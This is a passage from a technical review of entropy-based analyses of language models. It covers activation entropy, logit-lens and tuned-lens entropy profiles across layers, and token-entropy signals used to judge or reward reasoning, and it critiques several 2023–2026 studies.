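Leaving out the first position doesn't solve the problem for every model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports how much of the variance in a model's activations lies along the first principal component, the direction in which they vary most. The figures below use passages of up to 128 tokens. Llama and Gemma ran without the usual beginning-of-sequence marker.

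| Model | All tokens (%) | Without the first position (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.66 | 3.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.24 | 91.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.79 | 8.69 |

These shares limit the entropy of the centred activations. For GPT-2, the entropy must be below about 0.6 bits when all tokens are included and above 4.6 bits when the first position is excluded. Excluding that one token per passage therefore makes GPT-2's activations appear to lie along at least two dozen directions instead of one.

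In Llama, one direction still dominates after the exclusion. Excluding the tokenizer's special tokens as well made no difference, so ordinary tokens at later positions must be the cause, perhaps because a few of them also have very long vectors. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues acknowledge that real models can have several such tokens, although their theorem covers only one. Gemma-2-2B has no dominant direction even before the exclusion. A researcher therefore must check the lengths of the individual vectors before interpreting a low entropy.

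### Whether low entropy makes better embeddings

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues accept that one token causes the dip, but argue that the model uses it to compress information and that this helps embeddings. They divide a model into an early phase that mixes information between tokens, a compressed phase from about 20% to 85% of its depth, and a final phase that refines the prediction. On MTEB, the middle layers of their models scored 10–20% higher than the early and late ones, with the best results between 25% and 75% of the depth, but next-token predictions kept improving up to the last layer.

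The overlap between the compressed phase and the best embedding layers is weak evidence that compression makes embeddings good, because the compressed phase covers about two thirds of the model. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's vector is very long in nearly every layer, so its length can't explain why some of those layers give better embeddings than others. The removal experiments could have tested the claim directly, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report their effects only on entropy, attention and vector length. If the embeddings were just as good without the long vector, compression in this sense would not be what makes them good.

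Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found that the layers with the lowest entropy produced poor embeddings. They tested whether a layer places a sentence closer to a paraphrase than to a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. For "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes", the misleading sentence replaces "open" with "closed". They ran 125,000 comparisons on factual statements and used another 4,752 examples based on image captions.

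With averaged token vectors, performance often fell briefly in the middle layers before recovering. Scores on MTEB classification, pair classification, retrieval and sentence similarity followed the same pattern. The low point was at 40–60% of the model's depth, around where entropy reached its minimum and began to rise. The best scores usually came from the last few layers, though not always the very last.

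They also trained linear probes to identify the input token from its activation. These probes did worst at middle depths too. Words and meaning were both hard to extract there, so the middle layers had not simply replaced information about words with information about meaning.

The three studies used different models and methods:

| | Skean and colleagues | Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Rizwan and colleagues |
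|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba, BERT, LLM2Vec | Pythia, Llama 3, Qwen2, Gemma | Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, two embedding models |
| MTEB tasks | 32, without retrieval | The same 32 | A smaller selection, with retrieval |
| One vector per text | Method not stated | Method not stated | Average of tokens, or last token for embedding models |
| Best layers | Often near the middle | 25–75% of depth | Usually the last few |

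All three agree that the last layer is often not the best source of embeddings. They may disagree about which layer is best because they used different models and tasks. Rizwan and colleagues saw no mid-depth drop in clustering or reranking. Skean and colleagues' main result is an average over 32 tasks, including both of those, and it can peak in the middle layers even if some tasks dip there. Nobody has yet run both sets of models on the same tasks with the same way of combining tokens.

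Averaging may also cause part of the drop. If the average includes a first token whose vector is very long, every text's embedding contains nearly the same large component, which obscures the differences between texts. Averaging can't explain the whole drop, because Rizwan and colleagues found a similar one when they probed individual tokens for word senses, without averaging.

The studies conflict over whether low entropy produces good embeddings, and Rizwan and colleagues have the better evidence. One of their embedding models, KaLM, is a version of Gemma 3 in which every token can attend to every other. Its entropy stayed roughly constant across layers, but some middle layers still performed poorly. Embedding quality can therefore vary independently of entropy, and an entropy minimum is a poor guide to which layer to use.

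Some researchers choose layers with high entropy instead. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) uses matrix-based entropy to select high-entropy layers of the large model as input for the draft model. The draft model has to predict particular tokens, so it may benefit from layers where individual tokens are easy to tell apart. But if the low entropy in other layers is caused by a first token with a long activation vector, this rule may partly just select layers where the first token's vector is shorter.

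### Centring, scaling and prompt length

Skean and colleagues don't subtract the average activation before computing K. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) does subtract it when computing a related measure to study training. Subtracting the average can change the result completely, as can scaling every vector to the same length. The table shows the entropy in bits for three versions of the four-token example. The last version adds the same vector to every token's vector. This added vector is ten times as long as the original vectors and orthogonal to all of them.

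| Token vectors | As they are | After subtracting the average | After scaling each to length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal, equal length | 2 | 1.58 | 2 |
| One of them 100 times longer | 0.004 | 0.004 | 2 |
| Large shared vector added to each | 0.075 | 1.58 | 0.075 |

Centring removes a component that all the tokens share, but has almost no effect on a single token with a very long activation vector. Scaling every vector to the same length removes that token's extra influence, but leaves the shared component almost unchanged. If the entropy stays low after both, that is better evidence that the tokens lie along a few directions, although scaling also discards any information that the model stores in the lengths.

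Longer prompts have a higher maximum entropy. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, the limit is 4.9 bits for 30 tokens and about 10 bits for 1,000. Skean and colleagues found that Pythia-410M's prompt entropy rose with length, but entropy adjusted for length grew more slowly. In their tests, repeating tokens lowered entropy in the middle layers, while random tokens raised it in the early layers. The text therefore affects the measure even in a model where the first token's activation vector is very long.

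A longer prompt also weakens the effect of one long vector. If the example had 1,000 other orthogonal tokens besides the long one, instead of three, the entropy would be 1.35 bits instead of 0.004. The same model can therefore seem to compress short prompts far more than long ones, even if it treats individual tokens the same way in both.

Researchers often divide a measure by its maximum possible value to make results comparable, but they use different maxima. *Spectral Entropy Collapse* divides entropy by the logarithm of the number of dimensions, which works in that paper because there are more examples than dimensions. For a 30-token prompt in 4,096 dimensions, that ratio could not exceed 0.41. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) divides effective rank by the number of tokens or dimensions, whichever is smaller, so every prompt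 can in principle reach 1.

### Diffusion spectral entropy

Another way to limit the influence of very long vectors is to use the distances between activations. *Assessing Neural Network Representations During Training Using Noise-Resilient Diffusion Spectral Entropy* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats a dataset's activations as points and defines a random walk that mostly steps between nearby ones. Diffusion spectral entropy is the entropy of the eigenvalues of the walk's transition matrix. Liu (2023) explained in a talk of the same title that this entropy is lowest when the walk is equally likely to step from any point to any other, and highest when the points are far apart.

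If entropy is calculated from which points are near each other, a distant point counts as isolated, and moving it further away should change the result little, whereas matrix-based entropy keeps falling as one vector grows. The result still depends on how the researcher defines "nearby", much as binned entropy depends on bin width.

Liao and colleagues used the measure mainly on image classifiers, where each point is an image rather than a token. Entropy generally rose as the networks learned. *Exploring the Manifold of Neural Networks Using Diffusion Geometry* (2024) likewise reports higher entropy in more accurate networks, across three groups of 200 networks.

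Liao and colleagues also defined a form of mutual information based on the same random walk. During training, the mutual information between activations and inputs rose on MNIST but fell on two datasets of natural images, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, so not all of these networks went through a compression phase. The mutual information between activations and class labels was more informative, rising when networks learned something that generalised and staying flat when they overfitted. It also predicted accuracy on the ImageNet image-classification benchmark across 962 pretrained image models, but computing it requires labels, which the entropy of the activations alone does not.

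## Entropy of the predictions decoded from each layer

The logit lens applies a model's output layer to the activations after every layer, although training fits the output layer only to those of the last layer. This gives a next-token prediction at each layer, and researchers can calculate the prediction's entropy. Unlike matrix-based entropy, this entropy needs only one activation per layer, but it also depends on the model's vocabulary and output matrix.

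### From one vector to one entropy

At a single position in the text, the calculation for each layer has four steps:

1. Take the residual-stream vector h after the layer.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides h by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain.
3. Multiply the result by the output matrix W to get the tokens' scores, called logits.
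4. Turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function and calculate their entropy.

The entropies of all the layers, in order, form the entropy profile for that position. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so its profile has 32 values between 0 and 17 bits.

Suppose h has two entries, 7 and 1, and the gains are all 1. The root mean square is √((49 + 1)/2) = 5, so the normalised vector is (1.4, 0.2). If the vocabulary has three tokens, whose rows in W are (1, 3), (0.5, 1.5) and (0, 0), the logits are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which have an entropy of 1.20 bits.

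A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe it as leaving out part of the model. The model's real logits are

W · norm(h + everything the later layers add),

and those of the logit lens are

W · norm(h).

At the last layer, the logit lens prediction is the same as the model's output. At layer 10 of 32, the logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining 22 layers added nothing to the residual stream.

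### Profiles with and without the final normalisation

Papers differ on the normalisation step. *TriLens* (2026), which uses entropy profiles to detect hallucinations, applies the final normalisation at every layer. The formula in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) has no normalisation. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, applies what it calls the "corresponding" normalisation, unless the vector is already the output of a normalisation layer.

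Without normalisation, the logits in the example would be 10, 5 and 0, and the entropy would be 0.06 bits instead of 1.20. The entropy would also depend on the vector's length. Doubling the vector to (14, 2) would cut it to less than 0.001 bits, but with normalisation it would stay at 1.20. Vector lengths can vary greatly between layers, so an unnormalised profile partly reflects length, and we can't compare it with a normalised one. The learned gains also affect the result, because they weight some entries more than others and can change which token is most probable.

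Some software returns the last layer's vector after normalisation but the others before it, so it is also important to check whether each vector is already normalised. Normalising the last vector twice, or normalising only that one, can create a false jump at the end of the entropy profile.

*TriLens* also decodes the separate outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. Normalisation rescales tiny and large updates to about the same length, so the entropy of a block's output doesn't reflect how much the block changed the residual stream.

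### Where the logit lens fails, and the tuned lens

On GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the decoded predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final one. But Belrose and colleagues report that the lens often failed to produce plausible predictions from GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the most probable token was often the input token. This failure doesn't show up in an entropy profile, because entropy is just as low when the probability is concentrated on the input token as when it is concentrated on a plausible next token.

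They also found that the logit lens was biased towards some tokens. They averaged its predictions over a dataset and compared the result with the average of the final predictions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the averaged final predictions of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B. Averaging cannot increase a KL divergence, so the individual predictions at those layers must have differed from the final ones by at least 4 to 5 bits on average.

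The decoded predictions change from layer to layer in a direction that an observer can anticipate, which a rational agent's beliefs shouldn't do. It is therefore hard to treat the sequence of predictions as a belief that the model gradually updates.

One cause is that the later layers' updates may not average to zero, in which case leaving them out shifts every prediction. Another is that a few of the vectors' entries have very high variance at some layers but not others. Even without these entries, the correlations between the remaining ones drift from layer to layer.

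The tuned lens corrects for both by applying a trained affine map before the normalisation:

W · norm(Ah + b).

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b. Belrose and colleagues froze the model and trained A and b for 250 steps, with 262,144 tokens per step, to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final prediction. For a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, A would have about 17 million entries, compared with 525 million for a new output matrix.

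In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better. A tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, almost as well as one trained on Vicuna. Using the transferred lens raised the KL divergence by at most 0.3 bits per byte on general web text and made no significant difference on conversations.

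The tuned lens also changes what the entropy means. It is a probe trained to match the model's final predictions, and its training penalises confidence in tokens to which the final layer gives low probability. Its entropy tends to be high when an affine map can't recover the model's final prediction from h. Logit-lens entropy measures how spread out the output layer's distribution is when its input is a vector that may be unlike any it received in training. A drop in tuned-lens entropy is therefore better evidence that a layer holds information about the output, although earlier layers could have held that information in a form that no affine map can extract.

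The logit lens is still common because it needs no training. *LLM Microscope* (2025) calculates entropy with both lenses. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which examines how models choose between scripts, uses the logit lens only on the last ten layers because the lens's predictions from early layers can be poorly calibrated. All the entropy profiles in the rest of this section come from the logit lens.

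### Entropy as a count of candidate tokens

In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026) interpret a rise in entropy from one layer to the next as the model adding candidates for the next token, which they call expansion. They interpret a fall as the model pruning candidates. Their formula omits the final normalisation, but their sample code applies it.

The candidates are the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to 60%. Changes in entropy between layers correlated well with changes in the number of candidates, with Spearman rank correlations of 0.83 for Llama-3.2-1B, 0.74 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.88 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.85 for Gemma-2-9B. Neighbouring layers also shared many of their candidates, so the candidate sets usually changed gradually.

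The correlations are not surprising, because both numbers come from the same probabilities, and a flatter distribution tends to have both a higher entropy and more candidates. They support using entropy as a stand-in for the candidate count. They don't tell us why the distribution became flatter, and the three-token example shows how much this matters:

| Logits | Probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Candidates |
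|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.20 | 1 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 1.47 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 1.20 | 1 |

Doubling the logits almost halves the entropy, and halving them adds a candidate, but neither changes the order of the tokens. Entropy therefore depends on both the relative sizes of the logits and their overall scale, so a layer that changes only the scale would look like one that adds or removes candidates.

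Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Lapras*, make the scale explicit by dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax. Doubling the logits is the same as halving the temperature. They also convert an entropy of H bits into an effective number of candidates, 2 to the power of H. The first row of the table has 2.3 effective candidates and the second has 1.6. (Their own entropy trajectory runs over reasoning steps, not layers.)

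The final normalisation removes the effect of the vector's length, but the scale of the logits can still change because part of the vector may lie in directions that the output matrix ignores. If that part grows until the whole vector is twice as long, normalisation halves the rest of the vector, and the entropy in the example rises from 1.20 to 1.47 bits. Trained models contain neurons that change the scale of the logits in roughly this way.

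Entropy also doesn't depend on which token has which probability. In the last row of the table, the first and third tokens have swapped probabilities, but the entropy is still 1.20 bits. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 99% at one layer and "Rome" a probability of 99% at the next, its entropy profile can be flat even though its answer changes. Ali and colleagues count this as an advantage, since tokens have no natural order. The overlap between neighbouring layers' candidates makes a complete change of candidates less likely, but small changes can add up over many layers, and the most probable token can change even if the set of candidates stays the same.

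Researchers can catch such switches by reporting the top token at each layer, or the KL divergence from the final prediction, alongside the entropy. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) reports a KL divergence alongside its entropy profiles for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model.

Ali and colleagues also repeated some of their analysis with Rényi entropies, a family that includes Shannon entropy and whose parameter α sets how much weight the most probable tokens receive. The profiles kept their structure for α between about 0.5 and 20, but every entropy in that range still varies with the scale of the logits and stays the same when tokens swap probabilities.

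### Family resemblances

The shape of a profile varies a lot between model families. Ali and colleagues gave a blank prompt to 12 GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 100 million to 9 billion parameters and averaged the profiles over the generated tokens. In the GPT models, entropy started high and fell gradually. In the Llama models, it started low, rose to a long plateau and fell only near the end. When plotted against relative depth, the profiles of different-sized models in the same family lined up.

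The low entropy in Llama's first layers may not mean that the model is already predicting the next token. The logit lens is least reliable in the first layers, where it often returned the input token in BLOOM and OPT-125M. Checking which tokens it assigns the highest probability in Llama's early layers would help settle this.

In a two-dimensional plot, the profiles clustered by family. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each profile by the most similar profiles in its training set, identified the family with an F1 score of 98%. However, it also identified the model's size range, out of four, with a score of 96%, which fits poorly with the claim that profiles cluster by family and not by size. With only 12 models, random splits would put profiles from the same model in both the training and test sets, so the classifier may have learned to recognise individual models. Testing it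 on models left out of the training set would better show whether profiles are similar within a family.

Families also differ in vocabulary size, so their ranges of possible entropies differ regardless of what the layers compute. Ali and colleagues standardised the profiles before classifying them, which reduces differences in scale, but they say they don't know which parts of the architecture or training produce each family's shape.

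Training seems to affect the entropy of the decoded predictions. *The Illusion of Superposition?* examines Coconut, a method in which a model reasons by feeding its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of a token. In a fine-tuned 12-layer GPT-2, entropy at the Coconut positions was low at every layer, while at positions where the model reasoned in text, it started high and fell by layers 8–9. In a two-layer model trained from scratch, entropy was instead higher at the Coconut positions than at the text positions. The models also differ in depth, so we can't attribute this reversal to training alone.

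### Task or output format

The same classifier could also identify which task a model had been given. Ali and colleagues asked models to continue a short children's story, count its words, or name its main idea or subject. They wrote each instruction in two versions and placed it before or after the story. In some prompts they shuffled the story's words to check that the classifier wasn't relying on its wording. Each model received 800 prompts per task.

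Across six instruction-tuned models, the AUROC for telling one task from the others ranged from 0.95 to 0.98. In a separate test on Gemma-2-2B-it, with sampled instead of deterministic answers, they checked how much each part of the profile contributed:

| Layers used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| First only | 0.68 |
| Middle only | 0.79 |
| Last only | 0.77 |
| First, middle and last | 0.86 |
| All | 0.90 |

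The last layer's entropy is simply the entropy of the model's ordinary output, so the other layers added a good deal.

It is less clear that the profiles reflect different kinds of computation, because they cover the generated tokens and the three tasks lead to different kinds of text. Counting words should produce a number, while continuing a story should produce narrative. Shuffling the story doesn't remove this difference, because a model asked to count shuffled words still answers with a count.

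In another experiment in the same paper, Ali and colleagues asked models to write a poem, a scientific piece or a chat log on each of 150 topics. The task was always to write about the topic, and only the format changed. The classifier identified the format with an AUROC of 0.99 for Gemma-2-2B-it and 0.98 for Llama-3.2-1B-it, about as well as it had identified the tasks. Differences in format alone could therefore be enough for the classifier to tell the tasks apart.

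Giving every task the same answer format, such as a single multiple-choice letter, could separate the effect of task from that of format. Holding out one version of each instruction would also help, since ordinary cross-validation puts both versions in the training and test sets. A classifier given only the generated text would be a good baseline, like the text baselines Garg used for probes. Until someone runs these tests, the task result is good evidence that entropy profiles vary with what the model is writing, but weak evidence that they vary with how it solves a problem.

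### Skipping the layers where entropy changes most

Ali and colleagues also tested how skipping layers affected the models' accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They took the most probable of the letters A, B, C and D as the model's answer, so guessing would score about 25%. For each question, they ranked the layers by how much entropy rose or fell there. They then skipped 10% to 50% of the layers, choosing those with the largest rises, those with the largest falls, or a random selection. Skipping a layer meant not adding its output to the residual stream.

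In the Llama models, skipping the single layer with the largest rise in entropy reduced accuracy to chance. In the base Gemma 2 models (2B and 9B) and the instruction-tuned 9B model, skipping the layers with the largest rises did more damage than skipping those with the largest falls. The instruction-tuned 2B model showed the reverse.

The conclusion that expansion is usually the more important of the two requires evidence that the damage came from losing the expansion, not from losing those particular layers. Random skipping controls for the number of missing layers, but not for their position. If one early layer in a 16-layer model is indispensable and entropy always rises most there, choosing by entropy would remove that layer every time, while choosing one layer at random would remove it only one time in 16. The entropy rule would then look far more damaging than random skipping, even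 if the layer's importance had nothing to do with candidate tokens.

This is a realistic possibility for Llama. Its entropy profile starts low and climbs to a plateau, so the largest rise probably comes early. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the first layer of Llama 3 8B creates the large-norm vector that the attention sinks depend on. Skipping such a layer could ruin a model's answers regardless of how the layer changed the entropy.

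A better control would skip the layers that the entropy rule chose for a different question, to match for layer position. If that did as much damage, the entropy changes on the question itself wouldn't matter. But if the rule chooses the same layers for every question, this experiment can't separate the effect of entropy from the effect of position.

The label "expansion" may also be inaccurate for larger skips. If entropy rose at fewer than half of the layers, skipping the 50% with the largest rises may also remove layers where entropy fell.

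Instruction tuning alone doesn't easily explain the reversal in Gemma-2-2B-it, because the instruction-tuned 9B model didn't show it. Ali and colleagues don't settle on a cause. Because of the reversal, a researcher can't assume that, in a new model, the layers where entropy rises matter more.

### Entropy can rise while predictions improve

A prediction can have lower entropy without being better. *Probing Information Distribution in Transformer Architectures through Entropy Analysis* (Buonanno, Rivetti and colleagues, 2025) measures both entropy and errors in the small, medium and XL versions of GPT-2. It decodes a prediction at every layer and position for 4,626 English sentences, all cut to 40 tokens.

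Entropy and errors both fell as the model received more of the sentence. The share of wrong top predictions also fell steadily with layer depth. Average entropy fell at first, then rose in the final layers, slightly in the medium model and more clearly in the XL model. Buonanno and colleagues suggest that the last layers may be spreading probability over a wider range of plausible words.

A simpler explanation is that the earlier predictions were overconfident. A layer that gives its top token a probability of 90% but is right only 40% of the time will have low entropy. If the next layer gives its top token 45% and is right 45% of the time, entropy rises even though the predictions are more accurate. Training favours this correction at the last layer because confident mistakes have a high cross-entropy loss. The paper's formula omits the normalisation that GPT-2 needs to produce its real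 output. If the calculation used a normalised vector only at the last layer, some of the rise there could also be an artefact.

In an appendix, Ali and colleagues argue that an entropy profile estimates how much of its training data a model has memorised at each depth. The gap between entropy and error also counts against this reading. Measuring memorisation this way requires the cross-entropy, which is the model's average surprisal on the actual text, but a profile averages surprisal over the model's own predictions. An early layer that is confidently wrong has low entropy and would seem to have memorised a lot, yet encoding the real text with its predictions would take many bits.

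### When the top token settles

Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, compared entropy profiles with each generated token's settling layer, the earliest layer from which the top prediction no longer changes. Hu ran six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters on nine prompts, always choosing the most probable token.

In five of the six models, more than half of the tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. The share ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, where the median token settled 87% of the way through the layers. Entropy rose and then fell, as in the *Entropy-Lens* profiles, but it fell around the middle layers, before most of the top tokens had settled. Hu proposes that the distribution narrows first and the top token settles later. Entropy can already be low while the top token is still changing, which is an example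 of the token-identity problem.

However, Hu's entropies are not directly comparable with the others. They cover only the 256 most probable tokens, with probabilities rescaled to add up to one, which caps the entropy at 8 bits. This can distort the early part of a profile. Suppose one token has a probability of 50% and another 100,000 tokens share the rest equally. The full entropy is 9.3 bits, but the truncated entropy is only about 0.05. If a later layer spreads its probability evenly over 256 tokens, both entropies are 8 bits, so the full entropy has fallen while the truncated entropy has risen sharply.

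The low share of late-settling tokens in Llama-3.1-8B may also have more to do with the text it generated than with the model itself. In one run of 2,048 tokens, the model fell into a loop and used only 45 different tokens. Repeated text is easy to predict, so its tokens may settle early. Comparing settling layers on the same fixed text would remove this difference.

Hu also used the logit lens, which can miss a token that an earlier layer has already determined but represents in a different form. Belrose and colleagues show an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which the tuned lens gave interpretable predictions before layer 21 and the logit lens did not. Some tokens that seem to settle late might therefore settle earlier under a tuned lens.

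## Entropy across generated tokens and reasoning steps

An entropy profile over layers holds the text fixed, but researchers who study reasoning usually fix the layer, most often the output, and track an entropy as the text grows. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers a competition problem, and researchers hope that a trajectory over those tokens, or over the steps they form, will reveal that a solution has gone wrong.

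### Token entropy, answer entropy and internal states

Token entropy, written H_t, is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at position t. Measuring it takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes these probabilities.

Answer entropy measures uncertainty about the final answer. To estimate it, a researcher cuts a solution off after some step, has the model complete it several times from there, and computes the entropy of the final answers. If four of five completions end in 12 and the other ends in 15, the answer entropy is 0.72 bits.

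Either token entropy or answer entropy can be zero when the other is not. If a model is equally likely to write "So" or "Therefore" next, its token entropy is one bit, but its answer entropy is zero if both words always lead to the same answer. After "Let me", the model may be certain to write "calculate", so its token entropy is zero, but its answer entropy is one bit if half of its completions end in one answer and half in another.

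Token entropy requires only the model's output probabilities, and answer entropy requires only text. Attention entropy and estimates of the mutual information between hidden states and the correct answer require access to the model's internal states.

### A few tokens carry most of the entropy

In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted 45.9 million tokens by entropy. Three DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen reasoning models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, generated the tokens while working on seven datasets. The 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy. Among the 20% that contributed most, the most common words were transitions such as "wait" and "but".

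That word count included only complete English words. Numbers, symbols and word fragments can also have high entropy, so the count doesn't establish what share of all high-entropy tokens are transition words.

The long tail also appears in smaller models. In *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models*, Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues (2026) recorded token entropies while four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. For the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 90% of token entropies were at or below 0.018, but the mean was 0.124, so the top tenth of tokens must have accounted for at least 87% of the total entropy.

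The average entropy over tokens then mostly reflects how many of them are uncertain. Suppose that 95 tokens in a passage of 100 have an entropy of 0.02 bits each and the other five have 2 bits each. The mean is 0.12 bits, and the five uncertain tokens account for 84% of it. If the number of uncertain tokens rises from five to ten, the mean rises to 0.22 bits, although the other 90 tokens are as predictable as before.

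Guan and colleagues use the average this way to stop a model from "overthinking". They divide the mean entropy of the most recent tokens by the mean of all tokens so far. When the ratio passes a threshold, they end the reasoning and make the model answer. In their example, a model solved a geometry problem correctly, but then made a calculation error while checking its work, got stuck repeating "Wait", and lost the correct answer. They report larger gains in accuracy than competing early-exit methods. But a hard step in the middle of a good solution would also raise the ratio, so a high ratio alone isn't enough to distinguish useful hesitation from useless hesitation.

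### Counting spikes

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EDIS*, argue that the order of the entropies matters more than their average. They describe two patterns in wrong solutions to mathematics problems: bursts, in which entropy climbs over a run of tokens, and rebounds, in which it falls and then jumps back up. Their Entropy Dynamics Instability Score, or EDIS, counts both:

- S_burst is the number of positions where H_{t+w} − H_t is above 1.36, for a fixed window of w tokens.
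- S_rebound is the number of positions where H_t exceeds the lowest earlier entropy by more than 1.33.
- EDIS = ½ (S_burst + S_rebound) × (1 + the variance of the entropies).

The thresholds are the ones they used for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and they say that other models need their own.

EDIS separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.804, compared with 0.673 for mean entropy, on 26,356 of that model's answers to problems from four benchmarks. Of the 10% of answers with the lowest EDIS, 91.1% were correct, compared with 61.0% of the 10% with the lowest mean entropy.

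These results are good, but they probably don't come from the order of the entropies. The lowest earlier entropy falls to nearly zero within a few tokens, since so many tokens have almost no entropy. From then on, S_rebound counts the tokens with an entropy above about 1.33, so shuffling the trajectory would hardly change it. S_burst compares only the two ends of its window, so an isolated spike after a low-entropy token counts as a burst even if the entropy didn't climb in between. The natural baseline would be a plain count of high-entropy tokens, which Zhu and colleagues don't report.

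The counts also grow with length. With a window of two, five tokens with entropies 0, 0, 2, 0 and 0 have one burst, one rebound and a variance of 0.64, so EDIS is 1.64. Repeating the pattern ten times raises EDIS to 16.4, while the mean entropy stays at 0.4. If wrong answers tend to be longer, EDIS will be higher for them even when their entropy follows the same pattern.

Zhu and colleagues also counted every jump of more than 0.7 between neighbouring tokens. Wrong answers had 1.7 times as many jumps as correct ones in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 3.6 times as many in Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They didn't divide these counts by length either, and they report no control for it.

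Choosing among several answers to the same problem is a better test because it holds problem difficulty fixed. Zhu and colleagues generated up to 128 candidates per problem and kept the eight with the lowest EDIS. Compared with eight unfiltered candidates, average accuracy rose from 29.9% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from 40.9% to 61.9% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Qwen3-4B-Instruct started at 58.8% and gained only 3.4 points. Part of the gain may come from discarding garbled text, since the paper's example of a wrong answer contains stray Thai characters.

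They also took a vote among the candidates, weighting each one by the inverse of its score plus 0.1. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the largest pool of candidates.

| Sampling temperature | Unweighted vote (%) | Weighted by mean entropy (%) | Weighted by EDIS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 43.7 | 41.9 | 50.7 |
| 0.6 | 55.6 | 49.6 | 67.8 |
| 1.0 | 39.3 | 61.1 | 63.3 |

The weighting formula gives EDIS an advantage over mean entropy. In the paper's example pair, the mean entropies are 0.16 and 0.57, so the better answer gets 2.6 times the weight of the worse one. The EDIS values are 7.9 and 110.8, so the better answer gets 14 times the weight. Voting by mean entropy is therefore much closer to an unweighted vote. At a temperature of 1.0, where mean entropy did best, EDIS was only about two points ahead.

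### Rewarding drops

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, use token entropy to train models rather than to grade their answers. They report that correct solutions contain more and larger entropy drops than wrong ones, and they add a reward for drops to reinforcement learning. For a reasoning phase of T tokens, the score is

ERR = Σ max(H_{t−1} − H_t − 0.01, 0) / log(T + 1).

Only correct answers earn the bonus, and a later phase of training rewards shorter answers. Jiang and colleagues don't penalise high entropy itself, because earlier work had found that uncertain tokens matter most for learning. In their tests, PEAR, an existing method that does penalise it, lowered Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 82.0% to 77.2%.

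At first sight, their observation contradicts Zhu and colleagues'. Over any trajectory,

total rises − total drops = last entropy − first entropy,

and over a long text the right-hand side is tiny by comparison. A solution with more and larger drops must have correspondingly more to drop from, and so more of the rises that Zhu and colleagues count against it.

The plots that Jiang and colleagues offer as evidence may resolve the conflict. They show smoothed running averages of entropy on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and the average falls further for correct solutions. A running average falls when later tokens are more predictable than earlier ones, which can happen with very few jumps, so the plots are compatible with wrong solutions having more spikes. However, the reward measures drops from one token to the next, not the fall in the running average.

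Training raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's score across five benchmarks from 63.0% to 68.4% in the best of four runs, and to 66.1% on average. Training that rewarded only correctness raised it to 64.2%. Three larger models gained about two to three points. Leaving out the first phase, which rewards drops, lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score to 62.9%.

It is less clear that the drops explain the improvement. The bonus is 0.3 times ERR, capped at 0.5. Before training, the model's reasoning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, contained 6.5 drops of more than 0.5 nats per 100 tokens, and its responses averaged 2,076 tokens. A typical response therefore had drops totalling at least 67 nats, which gives an ERR of almost 9 and an uncapped bonus of about 2.6. By the published formula, nearly every correct answer would have earned the full 0.5 from the start, so the reward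 could not have favoured one correct answer over another.

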